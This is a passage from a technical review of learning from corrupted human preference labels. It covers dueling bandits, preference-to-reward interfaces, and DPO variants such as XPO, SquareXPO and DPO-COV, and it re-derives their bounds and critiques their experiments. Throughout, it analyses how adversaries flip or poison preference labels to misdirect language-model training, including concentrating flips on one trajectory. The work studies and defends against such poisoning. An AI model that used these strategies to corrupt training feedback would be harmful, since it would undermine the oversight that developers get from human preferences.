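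The claim that a copy receives only its share of the corruption fails against a strong adversary. A weak adversary chooses its corruption before COBE draws a copy, so the third copy receives an eighth of it on average. A strong adversary can wait until a cautious copy tries a particular option and corrupt that observation. Even if the third copy's guess is correct, it may then receive far more corruption than it can tolerate. The test no longer helps, because it needs at least one reliable copy.

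In the example with a million rounds, COBE runs 11 copies, with guesses up to about a million. Each copy tolerates about 1,030 units of corruption, including the margin for a 1% failure probability. A strong adversary could therefore exceed the tolerance of all 11 with about 11,000 units (own calculation). This total is roughly √T times the number of copies, and the number of copies grows only logarithmically with T, so the barrier matches the one in the impossibility result up to a logarithmic factor.

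This step would work if each copy had enough tolerance for its full guess, but the cautious copies would then explore far more. With COBE's sampling rates, the bound on regret on clean data would rise from d√T to about √d·T^(3/4), or from 10,000 to about 100,000 for d = 10 and a million rounds (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

With preference labels, the learner would also have to compare copies differently. A duel between two options chosen by the same copy shows which option is better, but not how much reward the copy is earning. The learner would have to duel one copy's options against another's.

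### When corruption shrinks over time

People who are still working out what they like may give poor answers at first and better ones later. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether learning is easier when the corruption has to shrink over time than when an adversary can corrupt feedback at any moment.

In this model, a person comparing options a and b chooses a with probability σ(r(a) − r(b) + c_t), where c_t is an error in the perceived reward difference. The error in round t has size at most c₀·t^(ρ−1), where c₀ sets the scale and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the imperfection rate. For ρ = 0.75 and c₀ = 1, the largest possible error is 1 in the first round, 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million (own calculation). Over T rounds, the errors add up to at most order T^ρ.

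The error may depend on the options shown and on the past, as with a strong adversary. Like the imperfection budget ω, it only shifts the probability of an answer rather than replacing the answer, as a flip does.

Cheng and colleagues prove that regret of order at least max(√T, T^ρ) is unavoidable, even if the learner knows ρ. Their adversary uses errors of only about T^(ρ−1), the limit in the final round, although larger errors are allowed earlier. These errors cancel equally small differences between good and bad options. The learner can't detect the differences, so it loses about T^(ρ−1) in each of T rounds, or about T^ρ in total.

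This is the same dependence on total corruption as for an adversary without the shrinking limit. Cheng and colleagues take it as a hint that imperfect feedback may be no easier to learn from than arbitrarily corrupted feedback. They treat it as only a hint because their model differs from earlier ones in having a continuous set of options and a strongly concave reward, which curves downward everywhere and has a single peak. But they also prove the same lower bound for linear rewards.

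The formal statement has an additional factor d on both terms, which seems too large for the T^ρ term. Cancelling the effect of one coordinate takes an error of about T^(ρ−1) in their construction, but cancelling all d at once would take up to d times as much, and the limit doesn't allow this. There is also an upper bound that conflicts with it. For linear rewards, consider an unweighted learner that knows ρ. The combined effect of the errors on its estimate is at most the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by √κ. For ρ above one half, this is of order T^(ρ−1/2)/√κ, and the regret is of order

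(d√T + √d·T^ρ)/κ.

This calculation, made for this report, also shows one way in which shrinking corruption is easier to handle. With κ and all constants set to one, d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.75, total corruption is about 31,600. The unweighted learner's bound is about 110,000, compared with 572,000 if the same total could arrive at any time and in any size. RCDB's bound for arbitrary corruption is about 326,000. When errors shrink, the learner doesn't need uncertainty weights to limit the damage from a few large errors at critical moments.

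The argument of He and colleagues also fails when corruption shrinks over time. Their adversary needs an error of 1/4 whenever the learner tries the disguised option, however late in the run. With ρ = 0.75 and c₀ = 1, such errors are impossible after the first 256 rounds (own calculation). The adversary therefore can't hide large differences between options forever, even though the limit on growth is the same.

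### Learning by small steps

Cheng and colleagues also present RoSMID ("Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling"), an algorithm that extends a 2017 method by Kumagai. In each round, RoSMID compares its current option with a nearby one in a random direction. The label gives a very noisy indication of whether the reward rises in that direction, and RoSMID takes a small step accordingly. It doesn't estimate a parameter vector or search through all options.

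The learning rate, which controls the step size, is proportional to 1/(d·T^max(0.5, ρ)). A higher imperfection rate leads to smaller steps, so a false label moves the current option less. When ρ is known, the regret is at most of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), up to logarithmic factors.

The proof starts with a weak regret bound and tightens it by repeating the same argument. If the regret is low, the current option must usually be close to the peak, where errors do less harm. This gives a smaller upper bound on the harm than the one first assumed, and hence a better regret bound. For ρ = 0.75, the exponent of T falls from 1.125 to 0.94, then to 0.84, and approaches 0.75.

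If the total corruption is unknown and need not shrink, the designer has to choose the learning rate in advance. Cheng and colleagues set it proportional to T^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 1. For total corruption of order T^ρ, the regret is then at most of order

d·T^α + √d·T^((1−α)/2 + ρ) + d·T^ρ.

They also prove that on some clean problem the regret is at least of order T^α. Smaller steps therefore tolerate more corruption but necessarily slow learning on clean data. With α = 0.5, RoSMID has the optimal √T rate on clean labels and sublinear regret as long as the corruption grows more slowly than T^0.75. With α = 0.8, it tolerates corruption that grows more slowly than T^0.9, but its regret on clean labels can be as high as T^0.8.

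At α = 0.5, this does not contradict the impossibility result of He and colleagues, which puts the barrier at √T, because the two results assume different reward shapes. That result requires an isolated option that the learner has almost no reason to try. A strongly concave reward has no such option, because comparing nearby options around any point shows which way the reward rises. To keep RoSMID away from the peak, the adversary has to distort these comparisons round after round. By the end of the run, the compared options are about T^(−1/4) apart, so each distortion has to be about that large, and over T rounds the distortions add up to about T^(3/4) (own calculation).

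The advantage disappears without strong concavity. Cheng and colleagues analyse Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, Yue and Joachims's 2009 algorithm, for rewards that are concave but may be linear. Its clean regret can be as high as T^(1−α), for α up to 0.25, and it tolerates corruption only below T^(1−α). Tolerating more corruption again slows learning, in the same proportion as with the threshold C̄. A language model's reward is unlikely to be concave in any convenient set of features, so the more favourable trade-off may not apply there.

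Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithms in a simulation with five features, a logistic link function and 100,000 rounds, averaging over five runs. They estimated the exponent of regret growth from the slope of a log-log plot over the last 1% of rounds. When RoSMID knew ρ, the estimated exponent stayed below ρ for every value from 0.5 up to 1, in line with the upper bound.

In a second test, with ρ at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the algorithms were not given the imperfection rate. RoSMID with α = 0.5 had the lowest regret. Sparring, a heuristic in which two learners each choose one of the options, came close but has no guarantee. Doubler, an older algorithm whose guarantee requires a linear link function, had the highest regret.

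These results are weak evidence about the worst case. The last 1% of the run is only 1,000 rounds, too few to establish a growth rate, and an exponent below ρ suggests that the simulated errors were milder than those in the lower bound. The rewards in the simulation range from −150 to 50, and at a difference of 200 the slope of the logistic function is about 10^(−87) (own calculation). The constants in the guarantee depend on the smallest slope, so the proof gives no useful bound for a run of this length. The simulation is therefore the only evidence for RoSMID's good performance here.

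## Repeating each comparison, 2025

RCDB collects one label for each pair and limits how far that label can move its estimate. Another approach is to ask the same question many times and average the answers, so that a few false ones have little effect on the result. Bogunovic and colleagues used repetition in a similar way for numerical rewards. In 2025, Yang and colleagues applied it to comparisons between trajectories by adding a defence to an existing method designed for honest feedback.

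### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need numerical rewards. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) showed that such algorithms can also learn from comparisons if an added component, the preference-to-reward interface (P2R), converts the comparison results into numbers. The learning algorithm runs a trajectory, sends it to P2R and receives a numerical reward, so the algorithm itself needs little or no change.

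P2R starts by running a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory. It also keeps a confidence set, which at first contains every reward function the designer considers possible. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, P2R does the following:

1. If it has already given this trajectory a reward, it returns the same number again.
2. Otherwise, it checks how much the reward functions in the confidence set disagree about the difference in reward between this trajectory and the reference. If they all agree to within 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a tolerance, P2R returns the difference according to any one of them, and nobody has to answer a question.
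3. If they disagree by more, P2R asks people to compare the trajectory with the reference m times. It calculates the share of wins, ō, and returns the reward difference at which the link function gives that share. It then drops every reward function whose squared errors, added up over all the trajectories it has asked about, exceed ε₀²/4.

For example, under the logistic function, a trajectory that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons gets a reward of about 0.41 relative to the reference (own calculation).

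Step 3 requires a known link function with a slope of at least κ. Wang and colleagues show why with an example in which the first of three outcomes always beats the second, and the second always beats the third. These answers reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so a learner can't tell whether the middle outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. When the answers vary, the learner can work out the distances from the share of wins.

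A simpler design would ask about every trajectory, but the number of questions would grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for each answer. Another option is to learn the whole reward function in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that, without a good existing dataset, this means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as the original learning task.

### The Eluder dimension

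The number of trajectories P2R has to ask about depends on the Eluder dimension, d_R, which measures how often a learner can encounter a trajectory whose reward it can't predict from earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two possible reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ noticeably on that one. Formally, for some ε′ no smaller than the chosen tolerance, the squared differences on the earlier trajectories add up to at most ε′², while the difference on the new one is at least ε′.

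Suppose a grid has 121 squares with five actions in each, and every combination of square and action has its own unknown reward. Knowing 604 of these 605 rewards gives no information about the last, so d_R is about 605. For a linear reward model, d_R is of order d up to a logarithmic factor, however many trajectories there are.

Whenever P2R queries a new trajectory, its confidence set contains a reward function that fits all the earlier answers but is wrong by at least ε₀ about that trajectory. Because d_R bounds how many times this can happen, with high probability P2R queries at most d_R trajectories in the whole run.

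This argument requires accurate labels, because the errors of up to d_R labels add up in the fit and might make P2R drop the true reward function. Wang and colleagues therefore require each label to be within ε₀/(4√d_R) of the true reward difference. The average of m honest answers to a repeated comparison is typically within about 1/√m of the true winning probability, and dividing by κ converts this into an error in reward. So m must be of order d_R/(κ²ε₀²), up to a logarithmic factor.

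The learning algorithm has to tolerate the error that remains. Let g(ε) be a reward error at which it can still find an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected reward is within ε of the best. When the states and actions fit in a small table and episodes last H steps, g(ε) can be ε/(4H) per step, since such errors add up to at most ε/4 over an episode. With ε₀ = g(ε)/2, P2R finds an ε-optimal policy in as many episodes as the algorithm would need with numerical rewards. This requires on the order of d_R²/(κ²g(ε)²) questions.

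When feedback is honest, P2R repeats each comparison so that it can work with almost any learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues also present P-OMLE, an algorithm designed specifically for comparisons, which uses one comparison query per round. In the case they compare, the number of queries grows linearly with d_R for P-OMLE and with the cube of d_R for P2R. However, P-OMLE's query count also depends on how hard it is to learn how the environment responds to actions.

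### The robust version

Yang and colleagues show that an adversary that can reverse any number of answers can make P2R learn the worst action. Their defence, R-P2R, assumes that the adversary can reverse at most C_loc of the m answers about any one trajectory. The designer knows C_loc but not the adversary's strategy. Yang and colleagues consider this limit plausible because intercepting and changing an answer takes effort.

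R-P2R uses a larger m and adds one step. Before converting the share of wins ō into a reward, it raises the share to

ō + γ(1 − ō), where γ = C_loc/(C_loc + m).

Yang and colleagues intend this shift to encourage exploration. A low share of wins may result from manipulation, so R-P2R raises low shares more than high ones. If C_loc is zero, the shift disappears and R-P2R becomes P2R.

The number of repetitions for each trajectory is

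m = max{256·d_R·ln(4d_R/δ)/(κ²ε₀²), 32·C_loc·√d_R/(κε₀)}.

The expression without C_loc keeps the randomness of honest answers small, and the one with C_loc does the same for flips. Since R-P2R asks about at most d_R trajectories, the total number of questions is at most

max{1024·d_R²·ln(4d_R/δ)/(κ²g(ε)²), 64·C_loc·d_R^1.5/(κg(ε))}.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, R-P2R then finds a policy that is ε-optimal under the true rewards, in the same number of episodes as before.

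This guarantee limits the number of episodes and questions the learner needs to find a good policy, but not its regret, the reward it loses in the meantime. To get a regret bound, a designer could stop learning once the policy is ε-optimal and use that policy from then on. If learning takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, the best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(2/3) over T episodes. For a million episodes this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T (own calculation, ignoring all other factors). An algorithm designed to keep regret low while learning might do better, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

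### What the shift does to the average

The shifted share equals (mō + C_loc)/(m + C_loc), so the shift has the same effect as adding C_loc invented wins to the record. Suppose m = 1,000, C_loc = 50, and a trajectory wins 600 of its comparisons under honest feedback, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. The table shows three cases (own calculations, using the logistic function).

| Answers reversed | Share of wins | Share after the shift | Reward without the shift | Reward with the shift |
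|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 61.9% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 50 wins | 55% | 57.1% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 50 losses | 65% | 66.7% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The shift reduces the error in the share from 5 percentage points to 2.9 if the adversary reverses wins, but increases it to 6.7 if the adversary reverses losses. The adversary chooses which to reverse, so the shift raises the largest possible error in this example from 5 points to 6.7.

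The shift also can't restore an order that flips have changed. R-P2R applies the same increasing formula to every trajectory it asks about, so the one with more recorded wins still ranks higher. Yang and colleagues mention that the shift preserves order, but that includes an order the adversary has already reversed. Extra exploration doesn't fix this either, because R-P2R returns the stored reward whenever a trajectory comes up again.

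In the proof, the shift counts as an additional error. Flips can move the average by up to C_loc/m and the shift can move it by nearly as much again, so m has to be large enough for both. Without the shift, the same proof would need half as many repetitions to deal with flips, 16·C_loc·√d_R/(κε₀) (own calculation).

The protection therefore comes from the size of m. Fifty flips move the average of 1,000 answers by 5 percentage points, but the average of 100,000 answers by only 0.05.

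### When more repetition helps

A larger m helps only if the number of false answers stays the same. Suppose 50 annotators are malicious and each can answer only once about any trajectory. Raising m from 1,000 to 100,000 then reduces their share of the answers from 5% to 0.05%. But if 5% of all annotators are malicious and the questions go to annotators at random, the expected number of false answers rises from 50 to 5,000, and the adversary can distort the average as much as before.

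The formula for m implies that, for any m, the guarantee holds only if at most a fraction κε₀/(32√d_R) of the answers about each trajectory are false. With κ = 0.196, d_R = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, this is about one answer in 5,000 (own calculation).

The answers also have to be independent. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for a related protocol, in which an evaluator ranks several copies of the same two items at once. They think it unlikely that one person would judge each copy independently. Someone asked the same question 1,000 times may just repeat their first answer, so the share of wins would be 0% or 100%. R-P2R would therefore need many people for each trajectory, and the link function would have to describe how their opinions are divided. Ni and Lai avoid the problem by requesting only one label per episode.

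### The grid-world experiment

Yang and colleagues tested R-P2R in a simulated grid of 11 by 11 squares. The learner starts in the centre and takes five steps per episode. At each step it can move up (average reward 0.7), right (0.8), down (0.2) or left (0.3), or stay where it is (0.5), so moving right is always best. The chosen action takes effect 90% of the time, and otherwise a random one of the five does.

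Each comparison is between two single steps, so a "trajectory" here is one square paired with one action. The reference trajectory is moving down from the centre. The learning algorithm is UCBVI-BF, an established method for small tables of states and actions. The adversary used its full cap to make every action except moving down look worse.

Over 25 million steps, R-P2R under attack chose the best action 24,429,701 times. P2R without an attack chose it 24,429,805 times. Both figures are 97.72% of the total.

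These results depend on repeating each comparison trillions of times. Yang and colleagues set m and C_loc by formula, with d_R = 605, ε₀ = 0.0025, δ = 1% and κ = 0.196. By this reference's calculation, m is then about 8 trillion and C_loc about 5 million, so the adversary falsifies about 6 in every 10 million answers. Collecting eight trillion answers about one action in one square would require roughly 1,000 from every person on Earth. A simulation can draw the total number of wins in a single step, but no designer could collect that many answers from people.

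With so few false answers, the experiment can't show whether the shift helps. Moving right wins about 64.6% of comparisons with the reference, and moving up, the second-best action, wins 62.2%. The flips lower these shares by only about 0.00006 percentage points (own calculations). P2R would almost certainly have learned the same policy with the same m and no shift, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing it against this capped adversary. The adversary also reversed only wins, the case where the shift reduces the error.

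The proof sets m cautiously. About 14,000 honest answers each for moving right and moving up would be enough to put their averages four standard deviations apart (own calculation). A designer could use simulations to choose a much smaller m, but would lose the guarantee.

Comparing longer trajectories would increase the required number further. κ = 0.196 applies to single steps, whose rewards differ by at most 1. If people compared whole episodes of five steps, the rewards could differ by up to 5 and κ would fall to about 0.0066. Even with the same d_R and ε₀, m would be about 870 times as large (own calculation).

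### A total budget spent on one trajectory

A cap on the total number of flips, like RCDB's, can't replace the cap on each trajectory, because the adversary can use the whole budget on a single trajectory. In the example with m = 1,000, 600 flips would reverse every win of the trajectory that wins 60% of the time under honest feedback. Its share of wins drops to zero, and the shift raises this to only 4.8%. The estimated reward difference falls from 0.41 to −3.0, or to the designer's lower limit if that is higher (own calculation).

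The damage is permanent, because R-P2R never queries this trajectory again. It can also affect other trajectories, because a single label that is wrong by more than ε₀/2 is enough to remove the true reward function from the confidence set. R-P2R may then use false reward functions for trajectories it doesn't query, or no function may fit the labels. In RCDB, by contrast, later uncorrupted comparisons of the same pair can still correct the estimate.

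To protect R-P2R against a total budget C, the designer has to set C_loc = C, since all the flips might fall on one trajectory. In the grid world, this requires no additional questions up to about 5 million flips, because the randomness of honest answers already requires 8 trillion repetitions. Each flip beyond 5 million requires about 1.6 million more questions per trajectory, or nearly a billion over the whole run, because the designer has to ask them about every trajectory even though the adversary may attack only one. If the flips were spread evenly over all 605 combinations of square and action, the same 8 trillion repetitions would be enough for about 3 billion flips (own calculations).

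## Language-model policies, 2025 to 2026

RCDB needs known features in which the reward is linear, and R-P2R needs many people to answer the same question. Developers of language models usually have neither. Newer methods collect one label per pair and train the model's policy directly. Their guarantees replace the linear reward model with the weaker assumption that Π, the set of policies the model can represent, contains the best one.

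### The reward implied by a policy

Training begins with a starting model π₀ that can already answer prompts. The goal is a policy π with a high value of

J(π) = average reward − τ · KL(π, π₀).

The second term penalizes the new policy for differing from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the responses a that the new policy generates, where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities that the new policy and the starting model, respectively, generate a in answer to a given prompt. The designer chooses the penalty strength τ. A small τ lets the policy generate responses that the starting model rarely would.

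The policy π* that maximises J multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r(a)/τ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = τ · log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + V,

where V is the highest achievable value of J for that prompt. V is the same for every response, so it cancels out when people compare two of them. A policy's log-probabilities therefore imply a reward difference for every pair, and the Bradley-Terry model turns that difference into a predicted label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels, without a separate reward model.

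For answers A and B from the first section, whose rewards differ by 0.4, the best policy at τ = 0.1 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by 55. At τ = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.5 (own calculation).

### Exploring beyond the starting model

Online DPO generates both responses with the current policy, collects a label and retrains on all labels so far. It discovers new kinds of response only by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO can fail even with two possible responses, if the starting model hardly ever generates the better one. For small τ, every policy it produces may stay at least 1/8 below the best value of J for ½·e^(1/(8τ)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at τ = 0.01 (own calculation).

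Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In round i, the current policy generates a response a_i and the starting model generates b_i. The label z_i is 1 if a_i wins and −1 if it loses. Let h_i(π) be the reward of a_i minus that of b_i, as implied by a policy π. The next policy is the one that minimises

ν ∑ log π(b_i) − ∑ log σ(z_i · h_i(π)).

The first part is the exploration term, whose strength is ν. It favours policies that make the starting model's responses less likely, which moves probability towards responses that nobody has compared yet. The second part is DPO's log loss, which is large when the policy predicts the labels badly.

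This is a form of optimism, the principle behind OFUL and RCDB. In the implied-reward formula, a lower probability for b_i means a higher V. So among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the exploration term selects one whose implied rewards give a high value.

After T comparisons, XPO finds a policy whose J is within √(C_cov · log|Π| / T) of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward scale. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest ratio between any policy's probability of a response and its probability under a fixed distribution, chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. With two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rarely the starting model generates one of them. The older guarantees that Xie and colleagues compare with XPO's depend instead on the ratio to the starting model's probabilities,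 which can grow exponentially with 1/τ.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in every round, but the exploration term makes the problem non-convex, even for policies that are linear in known features before rescaling. Standard training may therefore not reach the minimum.

### From log loss to square loss

SquareXPO, by Weng and colleagues, makes XPO robust by changing how it measures prediction errors. A policy predicts an average label of 2σ(h_i) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. SquareXPO minimises

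ν ∑ log π(b_i) + ∑ (2σ(h_i(π)) − 1 − z_i)².

(The published pseudocode subtracts the squared errors. This appears to be a misprint, because minimising that expression would favour bad predictions.)

The squared error of one label can't exceed 4, while log loss has no upper limit. If the policy implies a reward difference of 10 and the label is false, the log loss is 10 and the squared error is about 4. At a difference of 20, the log loss rises to 20 and the squared error stays at about 4 (own calculation).

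The choice between log loss and square loss matters when one policy has to fit many pairs at once. With only one pair it would make no difference, because both losses are smallest when the predicted winning rate equals the observed one. Under log loss, a false label pulls the implied difference twice as hard on a near-certain pair as on an evenly matched one. Under square loss, the pull at a difference of 10 is almost 3,000 times weaker than on an evenly matched pair. The disadvantage of square loss is that an honest label pulls just as weakly when the policy is confidently wrong (own calculations).

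With probability at least 1 − δ, the J of SquareXPO's policy is within order

G · (√(log(|Π|T/δ)/T) + η)

of the best, where η is the corrupted fraction. The factor G contains √C_cov, the scale of the rewards and a logarithm of T. The result also covers people who randomly reverse their own answers to protect their privacy. If they do so with probability p, the first term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p), and so does η if the corruption happens after the randomisation.

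### Why the error is η and not √η

Zhou and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for fixed datasets, the error from corruption is at most of order √η. Weng and colleagues later reduced this bound to order η. At η = 1%, the corruption term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, before multiplying by G.

A simplified version of the argument leaves out the exploration term. Let e_i be the predicted average label for pair i minus the true one. The learner's policy has the smallest total squared error, so it fits the observed labels at least as well as the best policy does. Expanding the squares over n rounds gives

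∑ e_i² ≤ 2 ∑ e_i · (z_i − true average label).

The bracket contains ordinary randomness and the effect of corruption. The randomness contributes at most order log|Π| in total. Replacing a fraction η of labels shifts the average label by at most 2η, so corruption contributes at most 4η ∑ |e_i|.

The corruption term 4η|e_i| shrinks with the prediction error, so we can use the inequality 4η|e_i| ≤ ½e_i² + 8η². Summing over rounds and moving the ½e_i² terms to the left-hand side leaves a corruption term of order η² per round, and the typical error is then of order √(log|Π|/n) + η. Bounding every |e_i| by its upper limit of 2 would instead give a total of 8ηn, hence an average squared error of order η and a typical error of order √η.

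No algorithm can avoid an error of order η. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 2η. The better one wins about ½ + η/2 of the comparisons. Replacing a fraction η of the labels with votes against it hides the difference (own calculation). Weng and colleagues draw the same conclusion from known lower bounds for simpler bandit problems, but those bounds don't establish whether the factor G is necessary.

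### Comparison with RCDB

The proof bounds the average gap over all T policies, so multiplying by T gives a regret bound of order

G · (√(T log|Π|) + ηT).

This has the same additive form as RCDB's bound, (d√T + dC)/κ, with ηT in place of C. For policies defined by d features, log|Π| is of order d.

RCDB's regret, however, includes both responses in each comparison, while SquareXPO's converted bound covers only the first, because the second always comes from the starting model, whose quality never improves. If users see both responses, the loss from the second grows in proportion to T. Xie and colleagues note that XPO's guarantee also holds for some other sources of the second response, such as a random earlier policy, which would reduce this loss.

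In the problem with d separate options used for the lower bounds above, C_cov is at most d, so SquareXPO's bound is d√T + √d·C, ignoring the reward scale and logarithms. The corruption term can be smaller than the dC that no algorithm can avoid against a strong adversary because that adversary uses its whole budget on the one good option, while Huber corruption affects every comparison at the same rate.

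SquareXPO's bound is large because G grows exponentially with the reward scale. G contains (V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max), where rewards lie between 0 and R_max and V_max limits the size of the implied rewards. RCDB at B = 1 corresponds to R_max = 2. If V_max is also 2, this factor is about 218, compared with 1/κ = 9.5 for RCDB. For ten options, a million rounds and η = 0.1%, SquareXPO's bound is about 2.9 million, ignoring logarithms, which is more than the 2 million that one response per round can lose at most (own calculations).

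log|Π| is an even bigger obstacle for a whole language model. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) policies, so log|Π| could be as large as 11 billion. Unless a much smaller set of policies approximates them well, the learner would need more than 11 billion labels for √(log|Π|/T) to fall below one (own calculation). The guarantee shows how regret depends on corruption without assuming a linear reward, but it gives no useful number for a real training run.

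The designer also has to know η, because the proof uses it to set the exploration strength ν. If the designer sets ν as if all labels were honest, the corruption term grows by a factor of η√(T/log|Π|). With log|Π| = 10 and a million rounds, this choice has little effect until about 0.3% of labels are false, but at 1% the term is about three times as large (own calculation).

### An adversary that can't choose its moment

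In SquareXPO's main model, the adversary fixes each round's wrong distribution independently of the samples in the other rounds. Weng and colleagues add that their online proof still holds if the wrong distribution depends on past rounds. The adversary can then adapt what it inserts, but it can't save its false labels for the comparisons where they would do the most damage.

The step from √η to η relies on this restriction. If a strong adversary reverses C labels of its choice, the shift is 2 in each of those rounds and zero in the others. The same argument then bounds the total squared error by order log|Π| + C, whereas Huber corruption with ηT = C gives log|Π| + C²/T. The corruption term in the regret becomes √(CT) instead of C, or about 31,600 instead of 1,000 for 1,000 flips in a million rounds (own calculation, treating G as constant).

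The unweighted learner compared with RCDB earlier had the same √(CT) term. SquareXPO also gives every comparison full weight, regardless of how much other evidence the learner has about it. For general policy classes, Weng and colleagues describe guarantees against stronger adaptive corruption as an open problem.

### Estimating the corruption of each label

RLHF-COV, from *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps the log loss and adds an estimate of the corruption in each comparison. It also addresses policies that score well only because the reward estimate is wrong, and it discourages needlessly long answers by subtracting a small per-token penalty from the reward.

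As in the model of Cheng and colleagues, corruption adds an unknown error, ξ_i, to the perceived reward difference in comparison i. The learner estimates these errors along with the policy, and a penalty of λ|ξ_i| on each keeps most estimates at zero.

Chen and colleagues derive an explicit formula for the estimated errors. If the policy gives the observed label a probability below 1 − λ (30% at λ = 0.7), the estimated error raises it to 1 − λ. This limits the size of the log loss's gradient with respect to the implied reward difference to λ, where the ordinary maximum is 1 (own calculation). A false label on a near-certain pair therefore keeps at most 70% of its influence at λ = 0.7 and 10% at λ = 0.1.

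The online version collects pairs as XPO does and uses the same kind of exploration term. Its guarantee is that a policy picked at random from the run has an expected value within order

(3 + e^R) · log T · √(C_cov · (log|Π| + S)/T)

of the best, where R is the range of the rewards and S is the sum of the true errors |ξ_i|. The value here includes the length penalty. The exploration strength depends on S, so the designer has to know or assume it.

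Multiplying by T gives a corruption term of order √(S·T). With S = 1,000 over a million rounds, corruption contributes about 31,600 to the bound before the other factors (own calculation). The bound matches the rate for clean labels only while S is at most of order log|Π|.

S is also a poor measure of label flips. If A beats B 60% of the time, hiding that preference for 1,000 comparisons requires an error of 0.4 in each, so S = 400. Reducing A's winning rate to 1% in a single comparison requires an error of 5, and reversing a label with certainty requires an infinite error (own calculations). The model therefore doesn't cover a strong adversary that flips even one label.

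The theorem doesn't show that estimating the errors helps, either. It requires λ to be at least σ(R), which makes every estimated error zero. This is because, with rewards in a range of R, the policy never gives an observed label a probability below 1 − σ(R) (own derivation). The guarantee is therefore for ordinary log loss with bounded rewards. It bears on whether log loss has any guarantee under Huber corruption, which Weng and colleagues leave open. If κ is treated as a constant, a corrupted fraction η corresponds to S of order ηT, which gives an error of order √η (own calculation). This is weaker than the guarantee for square loss.

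The extra computation is small. The basic form of RLHF-COV optimises a reward model, the errors and the policy together, but Chen and colleagues prove that an equivalent form, DPO-COV, needs only the policy. The formula for the errors uses log-probabilities that DPO already calculates. Training several reward models, which they mention as an alternative, requires much more computation. The main computational burden, as with XPO and SquareXPO, is retraining a language model on all past comparisons after every label, so practical versions collect a large batch of labels between updates.

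### Experiments with language models

Weng and colleagues tested three loss functions, including square loss, on GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. They used two datasets. One contained 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial decisions. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety preferences, from which they took 1,442 pairs for training. In both, they reversed about 38% of the labels at random to simulate privacy protection. Another language model then judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's.

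On PKU-SafeRLHF, square loss won 61.6% of the comparisons, and the two versions of log loss won 61.5% and 62.0%. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 2 to 3 percentage points. On the financial data, all three won between 63.8% and 65.8%. Training used a fixed dataset and the corrupted fraction η was zero, so these experiments test neither SquareXPO's online learning nor its defence against an adversary.

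Chen and colleagues used a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the trained models beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Method | Fixed data, original labels | Fixed data, 25% reversed at random | Online, no added corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-COV | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |
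| Error estimates only | 7.04% | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| Pessimism (fixed data) or exploration (online) only | 5.50% | 5.92% | 6.23% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Starting model | 4.92% | 4.92% | 4.92% |

With a quarter of the labels reversed, the version that only estimates errors did best. It used λ = 0.1, which limits the effect of false labels far more than the full method's 0.7. But the differences are small, and the results give no margins of error. The pessimistic method improved when a quarter of its labels were reversed, which suggests that changes of 0.4 points can be due to chance. The theorem's conditions exclude λ = 0.1, and they also exclude λ = 0.7 unless the rewards span less than 0.85 (own calculation).

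Only the last column gives results for online learning. Training ran for three rounds, with labels from an automatic preference model mixed with half of the original dataset. The full method did best, while exploration alone did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues added no false labels in this test, so neither they nor Weng and colleagues tested online learning and deliberate corruption together.

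Defences for fixed datasets have been tested against more realistic attacks, but mostly on simpler policies. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) ranks comparisons by how far a flipped label could move the policy during training. The ranking depends on the two responses and not on the label, so an adversary can't change it by flipping labels. One defence removes the highest-ranked comparisons and another reduces their weight. The main tests used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels reversed. When the flips targeted the highest-ranked comparisons, removal reduced the divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, removal combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting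 parameters gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. These policies used 384 fixed text features, and small nonlinear policies received only preliminary tests. The ranking also requires the complete dataset, whereas an online learner has to decide how much to trust each label as it arrives.

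## Several feedback sources and late labels, 2026

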